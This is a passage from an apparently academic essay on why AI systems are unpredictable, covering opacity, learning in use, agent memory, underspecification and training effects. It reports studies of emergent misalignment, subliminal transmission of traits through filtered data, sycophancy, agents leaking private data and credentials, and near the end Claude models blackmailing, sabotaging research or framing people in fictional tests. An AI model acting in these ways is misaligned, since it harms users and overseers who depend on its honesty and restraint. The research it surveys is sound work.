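Beisbart, however, takes the Game of Life as evidence that existing definitions of opacity are too narrow. Its rules are simple, but he considers its simulations intuitively opaque because people struggle to understand how the outcomes arise. He also imagines a super-scientist, Susan, who knows and has checked every computation in a simulation, but may still not grasp how the computations are connected or be able to say what would have happened if one had gone differently. He therefore calls a method opaque to the extent that average scientists who have set it up find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise.

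On this account, understanding includes the ability to answer what-if questions. One of Beisbart's examples is HadCM3, a British climate model that predicted a rise in global average sea level of 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. A scientist who understood this result could say how the figure would change if the model treated clouds differently, or what changes would bring it down to 0.32 metres. Scientists can run the model again to find out, but Beisbart argues that the computing time this takes is a sign of opacity.

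This definition brings opacity and unpredictability much closer together. If I can't say what a system would do with a slightly different input unless I run it, I can't predict it by thought alone. But the connection comes largely from the definition, which counts a failure to predict as part of opacity. Citing opacity in Beisbart's sense as the cause of unpredictability therefore explains rather little. Humphreys's narrower sense is more useful for testing the causal claim, because it allows for cases where one occurs without the other, such as the thermostat and the Game of Life.

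### Trusting a record instead of an explanation

The thermostat's owner relied on its record, and some philosophers think a record is also enough to justify trusting AI. In 2018, Juan Durán and Nico Formanek defended a view called computational reliabilism. According to a later statement of the view by Durán and Karin Jongsma, quoted by Doboszewski and Elder, researchers are justified in believing an AI system's results if a reliable process yields trustworthy results most of the time, even if nobody understands the process. People trusted microscopes and many other instruments on similar grounds before they could explain them in detail.

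But a record supports predictions only about conditions like those in which it was made. The owner has watched the thermostat for one year in one house, so he can't tell from his notes what it will do when its battery runs low, or whether it has a holiday setting that will switch the heating off next August. An AI model's test score has the same weakness. Developers usually set aside some of their data at random and test the trained model on those examples. Duede explains that a good score supports confidence in the model's results for further data of the same kind, and adds that nobody has yet established other good grounds for trusting an unexplained network.

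Duede and Davey extend this point with an example from mathematics. In 1977 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no neighbouring regions match. Their program took over a month to check 1,834 cases, and no human has checked them all by hand. But Appel and Haken knew what the program was doing at each step, because it carried out their own reasoning. Suppose someone now trains a neural network to identify which of these cases can be coloured with four colours, and the network has never made a mistake. Within a minute, it classifies all 1,834 as colourable. Duede and Davey hold that the network's record makes this good evidence but not a proof, since nobody knows what procedure the network is following or whether it will fail on the next case.

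Their remedy is to attach a proof-checker that people understand. It then doesn't matter how opaque the network is, because the checker will reject any faulty proof. It is easy to predict that any proof that passes will be correct, even though nobody can predict whether the network will find one. Complaints about late fees don't come with proofs, so the shop can't use this remedy directly.

### The dispute over opaque models in science

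The dispute about track records matters in practice because scientists have to decide whether to use opaque models. Humphreys wrote that computational methods "push humans away from the centre" of the pursuit of knowledge. Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, argues that this is too pessimistic, because scientists can keep meaningful control over important parts of machine learning that Humphreys neglected. In Ratti's account, control increases as scientists become better able to check that a tool meets their field's standards and to trace how it reached its result.

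Duede had earlier argued that opacity does no harm when a network only suggests ideas. In one case, mathematicians trained a network to predict a knot's "signature", an algebraic property, from its geometric properties. The network was right 78% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing. The mathematicians then identified the geometric properties it relied on most and used three of them to form a conjecture. Ordinary mathematics justifies the eventual result, so the result would stand even if the network were wrong about half of all knots.

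Doboszewski and Elder defend opaque methods in a harder case, the imaging of black holes. The Event Horizon Telescope combines signals from radio dishes around the world, but it collects so little of the incoming light that many different images would fit the data. Astronomers therefore reconstruct each image with several methods and compare the results. Most of the methods produce a bright ring, but the positions of bright spots on the ring vary with the method, so the astronomers don't trust the spots. Doboszewski and Elder think that an opaque neural network could join these methods, as long as the others supply independent checks on it.

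They are much less comfortable with existing simulations of the hot gas around Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy. The telescope's researchers compared these simulations with eleven facts drawn from observation, and no simulation matched all eleven. Six seemed to, until the researchers ran them for longer. Doboszewski and Elder argue that nobody can confidently say which features of the simulations explain their successes and failures. The simulations' opacity makes it hard to know what to fix, and they lack the good record that made opacity tolerable in the imaging case.

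*On Humphreys opacity, reverse engineering and social externalities of LLMs* (2026), a post on the group blog Crooked Timber, points out that neither users nor engineers can follow the steps behind a language model's output in real time. An earlier post there that year also takes up Humphreys's idea, and treats such ignorance as a trade-off in which people weigh the value of the output against what it would take to watch the process. It notes that physicists kept using some simulations that were inscrutable in practice. Following the steps in real time matters for prediction because, even if an engineer can reconstruct a run afterwards, an agent may already have deleted a database by then. Wiener had the same worry about fast machines in 1960.

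### How much opacity adds

The formula for unpredictability from Zhou and colleagues offers a way to measure how much opacity contributes. We can compare the errors of the best forecaster who has only the system's inputs and past results with those of the best forecaster who has the same budget but also understands the system's inner workings. The difference between their errors is due to opacity.

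In the earlier example, the shop's model routes one type of complaint correctly 70% of the time, and a forecaster who can't tell which complaints it will misroute has an average squared error of 0.21. If an engineer who understood the weights could identify every failure beforehand, their error would be 0, and opacity would account for the full 0.21. If the failures came from random draws with a seed nobody could see, the engineer would do no better than the shop, and opacity would account for none of it. Opacity also adds almost no error for the sealed thermostat in ordinary weather, because its owner already forecasts it almost perfectly.

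The difference is probably largest for inputs nobody has tried. Anyone who reads the two-weight sorter's weights, +2 for "charged" and −3 for "late", can work out that it will send every complaint containing both words to the delivery desk, including complaints no customer has written yet. Nobody can do this for a large language model, so its developers have to try it on examples and infer the rest. Opacity is a good explanation of why the field relies so heavily on testing.

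Opacity also explains why failures in new conditions come as a surprise. Ratti describes "shortcuts", in which a network gets high scores by using features that have little to do with its task. A network might classify medical images as cancer or non-cancer using non-medical information in the images. Suppose one hospital marks the corner of its cancer patients' scans. A network that relies on tumours and one that relies on the mark could get the same score there, so their past results would not distinguish them. The second network would fail at a hospital that doesn't mark its scans, and someone who could read both networks would have predicted this.

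The network would have failed just as badly if everyone had been able to read it, because reading its weights does not change them. Opacity explains why nobody at the second hospital was warned, but the data and the training caused the mistake.

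## Systems that keep learning while in use

The second hospital could have tested the network on its own scans before relying on it, and the result would have held as long as the weights and the kind of scan stayed the same. With a system that keeps learning, even that result may go out of date. Andreas Matthias's argument about responsibility is about such systems.

### Matthias's argument

Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, an article from 2004, argued that nobody may be responsible for what some learning machines do. The argument goes roughly like this:

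1. Some machines change the rules they act on while they are in operation.
2. The changes depend on the people and situations a machine meets, which its maker can't predict or control.
3. So the maker can't, even in principle, predict what the machine will do in a given situation.
4. People are responsible only for what they control, and control requires knowing the relevant facts.
5. So the maker isn't responsible. If the operator has no control either, nobody is.

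In three of Matthias's four examples, a machine learns something after leaving the manufacturer, and what it learned plausibly contributes to the accident. A Mars vehicle stores images of the ground it has crossed, along with estimates of how hard the crossing was, and uses them to choose its route. One day it falls into a hole. An adaptive lift leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, which causes a large financial loss. An advanced version of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, learns that galloping saves its battery and then runs into a small child.

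The fourth example doesn't fit so well. A program looks for lung cancer cells in microscope images, in places that have no experienced pathologist. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, but as a result it raises more false alarms, which can cause healthy patients great distress and expense. Nothing in this description requires the program to learn after delivery, and a version that didn't would raise the same false alarms. Matthias even supposes that people know the program's limitations beforehand. Its makers might predict quite accurately how often it will be wrong, but not which patients it will be wrong about. This uncertainty comes from the program's error rate, and perhaps from its opacity.

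Elsewhere in the article, Matthias also relies partly on opacity. He describes programmers losing control in several ways, including neural networks whose contents nobody can read and software agents that act out of their makers' sight. A system that does not learn while in use can have both features.

Most of the replies dispute the claim that responsibility requires control. Marino and Tamburrini (2006), in *Learning robots and human responsibility*, point out that the law already holds parents, pet owners and factory owners liable for some harms they did not control. Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, imagines an engineer who sends out an autonomous vehicle without trying to reduce the risks. She can't predict its behaviour precisely, but she is still to blame when it injures someone. Johnson (2014), in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?*, argues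 that a responsibility gap will arise only if people choose to accept one. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, traces every AI output back to layers of human decisions, starting with the choice of what the system should optimise.

These replies may be right about responsibility, but they don't refute the claim about prediction. Hilbert agrees that AI outputs are "notoriously unpredictable". Königs's engineer can't foresee the vehicle's moves, though she could have foreseen that it was dangerous.

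Marino and Tamburrini challenge Matthias's account of where the unpredictability comes from, tracing it instead to the problem of induction. No finite set of examples guarantees that a rule learned from them will hold for the next case. This affects a system that finished learning in the laboratory just as much as one that keeps learning while in use. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, likewise argue that responsibility gaps can arise without learning machines, for instance in large bureaucracies.

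### A lift that learns

To see what learning in use adds, we can write down the rule for it. A simple version is the gradient descent that trained the shop's complaint sorter, applied to inputs that arrive after release:

*w*ₜ₊₁ = *w*ₜ − *η* *g*ₜ

Here *w*ₜ is the weights just before input *t*, *g*ₜ is the gradient of the loss on that input, and *η* is the step size. The weights after 1,000 inputs therefore depend on the starting weights and on all 1,000 inputs. Suppose a forecaster wants to predict how the system would respond if a customer wrote a certain sentence next month. If the model is frozen, the weights and the prompt are enough to work out the probabilities of its possible responses, but if it learns in use, the forecaster also has to know what everyone else will write before then.

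A small example shows how much this matters. Suppose a lift in a 90-floor building waits, when idle, at the average of all the floors from which people have called it. If it is waiting at floor *x*ₜ when call number *t* comes from floor *y*ₜ, it will next wait at

*x*ₜ₊₁ = *x*ₜ + (*y*ₜ − *x*ₜ)/*t*

This is the same rule as before, with a loss of ½(*x* − *y*)² and a step size of 1/*t*. By Monday evening the lift has had 100 calls, from floor 20 on average. If it gets another 100 on Tuesday, from floor *m* on average, it will wait at floor 10 + *m*/2 on Wednesday morning. After an ordinary Tuesday, that is floor 20. If every call on Tuesday comes from a conference on floor 34, it is floor 27. The maker knows the rule but can't predict on Monday where the lift will wait on Wednesday, because that depends on whether anyone has booked a conference.

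But Matthias's "in principle" is too strong for this lift. On Monday, the maker can be certain that the lift will wait somewhere between floors 10.5 and 55 on Wednesday, since all the calls come from floors 1 to 90. If the maker's forecast of Tuesday's average is wrong by 4 floors, the forecast for Wednesday will be wrong by only 2. By Tuesday night, a technician with the log of calls can calculate Wednesday's waiting position exactly. In a building with steady traffic, the lift would be about as predictable as the sealed thermostat, so learning in use isn't enough to make a system unpredictable.

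Other learners are harder to forecast. A single correction to the shop's sorter was enough to send the next late-fee complaint to the other desk. Some systems also affect their own inputs. For example, a website that learns which videos to recommend changes what people watch, and then learns from that. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and adjusts to the results, and Matthias stresses that its maker has to permit errors so that it can improve.

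### Guarantees about the average

Matthias concedes that it may be possible to prove that a learning lift will eventually reach the shortest overall waiting time. Proofs of this general kind exist, and some assume nothing about the inputs.

Orabona (2019), in *Online Learning*, introduces them with a guessing game. In each round, an opponent picks a secret number between 0 and 1, the learner guesses it, and the learner pays a penalty equal to the squared difference. The learner's regret after *T* rounds is

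*R*(*T*) = Σ *ℓ*ₜ(*x*ₜ) − minₓ Σ *ℓ*ₜ(*x*)

where both sums run from round 1 to round *T*, *x*ₜ is the guess in round *t* and *ℓ*ₜ is that round's penalty. The second sum is the total for the best single guess, chosen with hindsight and used in every round. Regret is therefore how much worse the learner did than someone who knew all the numbers but had to stick to one guess.

A good strategy is to guess the average of the earlier numbers, which is what the lift does if we measure height from 0 at the bottom of the building to 1 at the top. Whenever the learner pays a penalty in round *t*, the total for the best single guess rises by (*t* − 1)/*t* of that penalty. The learner falls behind by the remaining 1/*t* of it, and no penalty is larger than 1, so

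*R*(*T*) ≤ 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*T* ≤ 1 + ln *T*

After 10,000 calls, the regret is at most 10.2, or about 0.001 per call. This holds even if someone picks the floors to make the lift perform as badly as possible.

A weaker guarantee covers many more problems. *Less Regret via Online Conditioning* (2010) explains that online gradient descent with suitable step sizes has a regret of order *GD*√*T* over *T* rounds for any convex, or bowl-shaped, losses. *D* is the greatest distance between two allowed settings, and *G* is the steepest slope of the losses. The regret per round therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√*T*. The version in *Playing Markov Games Without Observing Payoffs* (2025) also returns to the nearest allowed setting whenever a step would take it out of range. The losses of large neural networks aren't convex, so this guarantee doesn't directly apply to them.

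We can prove these bounds without forecasting the inputs because they only compare totals. They guarantee almost nothing about a single call, so the executive on floor 34 may still wait half an hour. Low regret doesn't mean good service overall, either. If calls alternate between the top and bottom floors, the best single waiting place is halfway up, which is half the building away from every call, and a lift that does no worse than one waiting there has no regret.

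In a footnote, Matthias dismisses statistical predictions because knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best performance is no guarantee against errors. Marino and Tamburrini make a related point about a different theory of learning, whose proofs show that a learner will probably be nearly right but don't rule out rare, disastrous mistakes. In *The risks of autonomous machines*, Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) argue instead that what matters is whether a machine's level of risk is morally acceptable. Whoever is right about the ethics, one side wants a forecast of average performance, which the building's manager can plan around, and the other wants a forecast for a particular morning, which the executive needed.

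### Tay

A prankster can't break the lift's guarantee because he can only choose floors. Pranksters had much more influence over Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which was designed to learn from its conversations. Microsoft released Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Users got it to post racist messages and praise for Hitler, and Microsoft took it offline after about 16 hours. The company apologised, saying it had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had overlooked this one. Microsoft already had a similar chatbot in China, XiaoIce, which had some 40 million users and which it considered a success. This fits Matthias's claim that the people a machine meets can shape its behaviour in ways its maker did not foresee.

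But Tay is weaker evidence about learning than people often assume. Some of its worst posts were users' own words, which they had told it to repeat, and a chatbot that did not learn from its users would have repeated them too if it had the same feature. Microsoft has not published enough detail to show how much of the rest came from learning.

### Frozen weights and growing memories

Freezing a model's weights reduces the unpredictability caused by learning in use. Copies of a frozen model stay identical wherever they run, and one customer's messages cannot change the weights that another customer relies on. Freezing also prevents catastrophic forgetting, in which learning something new suddenly erases what a network had learned before.

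Freezing a model doesn't make it predictable. *Liability regimes in the age of AI*, by researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, attributes the unpredictability of frozen systems mainly to unrepresentative training data and to overfitting, in which a model fits its examples so closely that it does badly on new ones. Neither cause depends on learning after release. The paper also notes that some networks carry an internal state from one input to the next, so the same input can produce different outputs at different times.

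Many agents now have something similar on a larger scale. Their weights are frozen, but they save notes about earlier tasks and put some of them into the prompt for later ones. The notes take the place of the weights in the update rule. Forecasting what such an agent will do next month therefore requires forecasting which notes it will have saved by then.

*Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ordinary use, with no attacker, makes these agents less safe. In the paper's example, an AI office assistant at a medical practice stores notes on one patient's diabetes treatment. Months later, another diabetic patient asks about medication, and the assistant copies the first patient's records into its reply.

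The effect of memory is hard to isolate because an agent's work also changes over time. Al-Tawaha and colleagues ran an email agent on 1,867 messages from a mailbox at Enron, an energy company then nearing collapse. Violations such as leaks of private information accumulated both with and without memory, because the emails themselves were becoming more sensitive. So the researchers copied the memory after every 200 interactions and tested the agent with each copy on the same 40 requests, without letting it save anything new. They counted a violation only if the same model behaved safely without the memory and they could trace the unsafe content to it.

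In two simulated offices, the violation rate usually rose as the memory grew. It reached about 30–50% for memory designs that search widely through old material, but stayed flat, often at 10–20%, for a design that favours recent exchanges. Shuffling the earlier interactions mostly did not remove the rise, which suggests that the amount stored matters more than the order. These figures are much higher than an ordinary office should expect, because the researchers chose requests on which at least one design had failed. With randomly chosen requests, the rates were lower but still rose.

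The same trend appeared in agents that work on a developer's computer, where a violation meant exposing a password or other credential. The violation rate rose with the amount of routine material in memory for all seven combinations of model and platform tested. GPT-5.4 reached 10% on one platform and 30% on another. With only 20 tasks, that is equivalent to two failures against six, so the comparison between platforms is less certain than the general trend.

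A separate program in the same study used each request and the notes the agent had retrieved for it to predict whether a violation would follow. It caught 97% of the violations in one simulated office and 98% in the other, but judging by its scores, around half of its alarms were false. It may therefore be fairly easy to predict a failure just before it happens, even if nobody could have predicted it when the agent was new.

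Memory can also affect the settings an agent chooses when it uses a tool, as *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) shows. For example, a user's wish to save money on travel might lead an agent to pick a cheaper and worse setting for an unrelated job. In 105 scenarios refined to provoke this effect, memories of such preferences degraded the settings at rates of 38–83% across eight models, compared with 5–12% for neutral memories. *MemEvoBench* (2026) reports substantial losses of safety when agents build up misleading memories, and finds that fixed warnings in the prompt aren't enough to prevent them. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how repeatedly summarising a memory can move it away from the facts, even without any bad input.

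One advantage of notes over weights is that people can read them. Some of the agents in the study by Al-Tawaha and colleagues keep their memory in plain text files, so an owner can inspect, copy or delete it. That makes it easier to find out what an agent would do today, but the owner can't yet read the notes that will shape its behavior next month.

Developers also replace frozen models with new ones. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become too flattering. OpenAI said that it had trained the new version partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that most of its tests before release had looked good. User feedback can therefore change a model from one version to the next, even when each version is frozen. A shop that rents a model over the internet may find that the developer has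 replaced it since the shop ran its tests.

### Locked and adaptive systems in law

Regulators usually approve a particular version of a product, so they have trouble with products that change themselves. *Liability regimes in the age of AI* reports a preliminary consensus in 2021 that vehicles should not keep learning after approval. The paper predicted that safety rules would prevent most systems that could physically hurt people from learning in use, and concluded that the unpredictability of systems that do not learn in use deserved more attention.

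The European Union's AI Act of 2024 allows AI systems to keep learning while in use. It defines an AI system as one that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", so it covers systems whether or not they keep learning. A high-risk system needs a new assessment if its provider substantially modifies it, but changes from continued learning don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and documented them for the first assessment. The 2021 draft contained the same rule, and *Liability regimes in the age of AI* objected that foreseeing the changes may be virtually impossible in some settings.

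A partial answer is to approve a range of behaviour in advance. The lift's maker can't tell a regulator where the lift will wait next year, but could program it never to wait outside floors 15 to 30 and ask for approval of that range. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does something similar for medical devices. A manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan" that describes the intended changes, how it will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer doesn't need to apply again for those changes, including any that the software makes automatically. This works only if someone can state the acceptable range and check that the device stays inside it, which is much easier for a lift's waiting floor than for everything a chatbot might write.

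As Hilbert notes, product liability law traditionally depends on whether a defect existed when the product left the manufacturer, but a machine may learn harmful behaviour later. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, requires courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning when deciding whether it is defective. According to its preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this causes. European legislators have thus accepted much of Matthias's argument about prediction but rejected his conclusion about liability.

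It is less clear whether an agent with a memory counts as a system that learns in use. In 2019 the FDA described an algorithm as "locked" if it always gives the same result for the same input and does not change with use. An agent that keeps notes does not meet that definition, even though its weights are frozen. A chatbot with no memory also does not meet it if it picks its tokens at random.

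## Why the outcome of training is hard to foresee

A locked algorithm has stopped learning, but its makers may still not know what it learned. If its unexpected behavior comes from its training, locking it leaves the cause in place.

### Two curves through the same points

Suppose the shop has records of four parcels. They travelled 100, 200, 300 and 400 kilometres and took 1, 2, 3 and 4 days. If *x* is the distance in hundreds of kilometres and *y* is the delivery time in days, one formula that fits the records is

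*y* = *x*

and another is

*y* = *x* + 0.1(*x* − 1)(*x* − 2)(*x* − 3)(*x* − 4)

At each of the four distances, one of the brackets is zero, so the extra term vanishes and both formulas fit perfectly. For a parcel going 250 kilometres, the formula without the extra term predicts 2.5 days and the formula with it predicts 2.56. For a parcel going 600 kilometres, they predict 6 and 18 days, respectively.

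More records of the same kind would hardly help the shop choose between the two formulas. Between 100 and 400 kilometres, they never differ by more than a tenth of a day, which ordinary delays would hide. If we replaced the 0.1 with 10, the second formula would predict about 8 days for the 250-kilometre parcel, and a few test parcels would show that it was wrong. So examples and tests constrain a model's behaviour near the examples, but far from them its behaviour depends on which formula the training procedure picks.

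Grote, Genin and Sullivan note in *Reliability in Machine Learning* that moving a single data point can greatly change the best-fitting curve if the curve is flexible. If the fourth parcel had taken 4.5 days instead of 4, the best straight line's forecast for 600 kilometres would rise from 6 days to 6.65, but the forecast of a cubic curve through all four points would rise from 6 to 11. Large neural networks are far more flexible than a cubic curve.

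### Many models with the same score

Machine learning researchers call this problem underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training pipeline underspecified if it could return many different models that do about equally well on the usual test examples. The paper compares such a pipeline to a set of equations with more unknowns than independent equations, which has many solutions.

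The complaint sorter shows how the starting weights can choose between the solutions. Suppose the shop adds a third weight, for the word "fee", and in the old complaints "charged" and "fee" always appeared together. Only the sum of their two weights then affects the score of an old complaint. Gradient descent also changes both weights by the same amount at every step, so the difference between them stays as it was at the start. Here are three versions of the sorter, trained on the same data in the same order until the sum reaches 4:

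| Starting weights for "charged" and "fee" | Final weights | Chance of billing, both words | Chance of billing, "fee" alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 2 and 2 | 98% | 88% |
| 1 and −1 | 3 and 1 | 98% | 73% |
| 3 and −3 | 5 and −1 | 98% | 27% |

All three versions handle every old complaint the same way, so testing them on old complaints can't show how they differ. But when a customer sends a new complaint, "Why is there a fee on my order?", two versions send it to the billing desk and the third sends it to delivery.

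D'Amour and colleagues studied real systems for image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. They retrained each system after changing only something arbitrary, such as the random seed, and checked that the ordinary test score stayed about the same. Then they ran stress tests, which use inputs designed to probe a particular behaviour, such as images with added noise. In every application, versions with similar ordinary scores performed differently on the stress tests.

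That variation distinguishes underspecification from a flaw in the data. D'Amour and colleagues mention a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on the ink surgeons had used to mark suspicious ones. The ink did help predict the diagnosis, so any network that scored as well as possible had to use it. Someone who noticed the ink could have predicted that every such network would do badly on unmarked skin. With underspecification, even someone who studies the data carefully can't say which of the possible networks the next training run will produce. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) accordingly measures underspecification by the number of ways to fit the data that give different predictions on new kinds of input.

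Language models may be less erratic than this suggests, at least on average. *PolyPythias* (2025) compared ten training runs with different seeds at each of five model sizes and found that performance and internal representations were largely stable, with some exceptions. But *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) found that an extremely small change early in training reliably makes otherwise identical runs diverge, though the effect fades quickly as training goes on. Both findings can be true because networks with quite different weights may get similar scores. A developer may therefore be able to forecast the next run's average score well without knowing how the model will respond to a question unlike any in the data.

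### Training as a complex process

Stein and Raidl offer a more general reason why training surprises the people who run it. They compare training to complex natural systems, such as populations of predators and prey, and argue that three features of training limit our understanding.

One reason is sensitivity to the starting weights. Stein and Raidl mainly mean sensitivity to the strategy for choosing them, such as the range from which a program draws random numbers. They cite a 2010 study by Glorot and Bengio in which the choice of strategy made a difference of up to 12% in test error. In another study they cite, a network learned its task with one strategy and failed to learn it with another. But developers choose the strategy and can test it, and the 12% figure applies only to networks built with the hyperbolic tangent function. The figure also doesn't show that two random draws under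 the same strategy would give such different results. D'Amour's repeated runs are better evidence that results vary between random draws.

Training also involves feedback, because the weights affect the gradient and the gradient changes the weights. When a clerk corrected the original sorter's late-fee mistake, the weight for "charged" rose by 0.73, with a step size of 1. If the weight for "late" had been 0 instead of −3, the same correction would have raised it by only 0.12. In a large network, each update can depend in this way on billions of other weights, which are changing too. Researchers have struggled to find a tractable theory of how individual weights develop in realistic networks, so they mostly run experiments and generalise from the results. Stein and Raidl note that researchers often design experiments to favour the result they want, and that some findings have not held up when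 others repeated the work.

The outcome of training is also sensitive to the data and their order. In 2009 Bengio and colleagues trained a network to recognise rectangles, ellipses and triangles, starting with regular shapes such as squares and circles before moving on to more varied ones. How well the network did on new images depended on when they switched.

*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) describes a network trained on 1,800 images to tell dogs from fish. Altering one of those images too slightly for anyone to see changed the network's predictions on 16 of 30 test images. Stein and Raidl take this to show that people sometimes can't foresee the effects of training data by looking at the data.

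Koh and Liang's example is evidence that the effect of a change to the training data can be calculated even when the change is invisible to the eye. They used the network's own gradients to calculate which tiny changes to the image's pixels would do the most harm, and retrained the network after each round of changes. The conditions were favourable. All 30 test images showed the same dog, only the network's top layer was learning, and the altered image, which contained both a dog and a fish, was the training example the network was least sure about.

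### Is some of the opacity irreducible?

Stein and Raidl conclude that some sources of opacity in machine learning may be irreducible, because removing them would fundamentally change how the systems learn. But they also say that a researcher who has the training program, its settings and the data has a complete description of the process.

That weakens the conclusion as a claim about prediction. Someone with a complete description and the budget for a whole run can find the final weights exactly by repeating the training with the same seed and repeatable arithmetic. LMSYS similarly got identical curves from two training runs. The problem remains for a company that wants to know how a model will turn out before it pays to train it. Whether a cheaper method could give the answer depends on the limits of computation, including the chaotic behaviour of some simple formulas.

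The conclusion is harder to dismiss if it is read as a claim about understanding. Stein and Raidl ask whether researchers can anticipate the broad consequences of a choice without exact calculation, and repeating a run doesn't give anyone that ability. But their argument shows only that the three features make understanding difficult. The three-weight sorter has all three in mild form. Its outcome depends on its starting weights and its data, and each weight's update depends on the other weights. We could still work out what it would do once we noticed that the difference between two of the weights never changes. Researchers may find similar regularities in large networks, and Stein and Raidl themselves suggest that a coarser description of training could help.

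### Knowing the data without knowing their effects

Anyone who had read the shop's old complaints could have foreseen the late-fee mistake. Nobody reads all the text that trains a large language model, so some surprises probably come from unread data. That can't be the whole explanation, because in experiments on fine-tuning (training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples), researchers chose or checked the data themselves and some of the results still surprised them.

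#### Emergent misalignment

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, describe an effect they first reported in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help, each paired with code that contained a security flaw and no comment about it. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. But it also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, for instance, it might reply that AIs should enslave humans. Another model judged 20% of its answers to a set of such questions to be misaligned, meaning harmful or contrary to what its developers intended. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. The newer GPT-4.1, after the same fine-tuning, gave them about 50% of the time.

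The researchers then varied the training data. Training on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example for a lesson on security. Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that the apparent intention behind the answers matters as well as their content. Asking the model to write its answers as Python code, which made them look more like the training data, also increased the rate of misaligned answers.

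Other narrow sets of bad examples have similar effects. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. The kind of misbehaviour varies with the training data. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on bad advice tend to give harmful recommendations. It also reports that researchers disagree about why the effects spread so widely, and that nobody can yet decide between the explanations because each rests on different models and data.

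Someone who read all 6,000 examples could have predicted the insecure code but would probably have missed the rest. Betley and colleagues write that their first results surprised even researchers in the field. A developer who knows about those results would now expect trouble from training a model on bad medical advice, so part of the original unpredictability was epistemic, and one experiment reduced it. More detailed forecasts may also be possible. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity on the test questions before fine-tuning could be used to predict how badly it would answer them afterwards.

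#### Subliminal learning

Unlike the insecure code, the training examples in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2026) had nothing visibly wrong with them. The researchers instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and then had it continue lists of numbers. They filtered out any reply that contained anything other than numbers and punctuation, then fine-tuned a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on 10,000 of the remaining lists. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. The researchers call this effect subliminal learning.

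Misalignment spread in the same way. A student trained on numbers from a GPT-4.1 model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code gave misaligned answers almost 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students of well-behaved teachers. The researchers had removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the data. They searched for remaining traces of the teachers' traits by reading the data, having another model check it, and showing it to a model without training on it, but none of these methods reliably found any.

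The effect usually disappeared if the teacher and student came from different original models. A theorem by Cloud and colleagues helps to explain why, and a simplified version of it fits in a few lines. Let *d* be the list of small changes to the weights that turned the original model into the teacher. For any prompt, let *j* be the list of slopes of the model's output, one for each weight. The teacher's output then differs from the original model's by about *j*·*d*, which means each slope times the matching change, added up. Suppose the student starts from the original weights and takes one step of gradient descent, with step size *η*, to reduce half the square of this difference. Its weights change by *η*(*j*·*d*)*j*. Multiplying that change by *d* in the same way shows how far it points in the teacher's direction:

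*η*(*j*·*d*)*j* · *d* = *η*(*j*·*d*)² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so a small step never points away from the teacher, whatever the prompt was about. If the student had started from different weights, *j*·*d* would no longer give the difference between the two models' outputs, and the argument would fail.

The theorem gives the direction of a small step but not the size of the final effect, which seems to be fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied models with public weights. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. A setting called the rank controls the size of that addition. In their tests, the effect was weak at very low and very high ranks, and it vanished when they trained all the weights.

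The result also depended on the system prompt, a standing instruction at the start of the model's context. Before training, a model called Qwen mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training at rank 32 on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, it mentioned them in 50.4% of answers if the system prompt was the same as in training, but only 19.9% if the prompt called the model ChatGPT. OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its fine-tuning service, so Nief and colleagues could not check whether their explanation covers the GPT-4.1 results. If it does, a forecaster needs to know the training settings and the later prompts as well as the data.

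Work from late 2026 likewise indicates that training data which look harmless can have harmful effects.

#### Teaching Claude Why

Unexpected effects of training can be welcome. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments at the AI company Anthropic on its Claude models. The tests put a model in a fictional situation where it could serve its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so 22% of the time.

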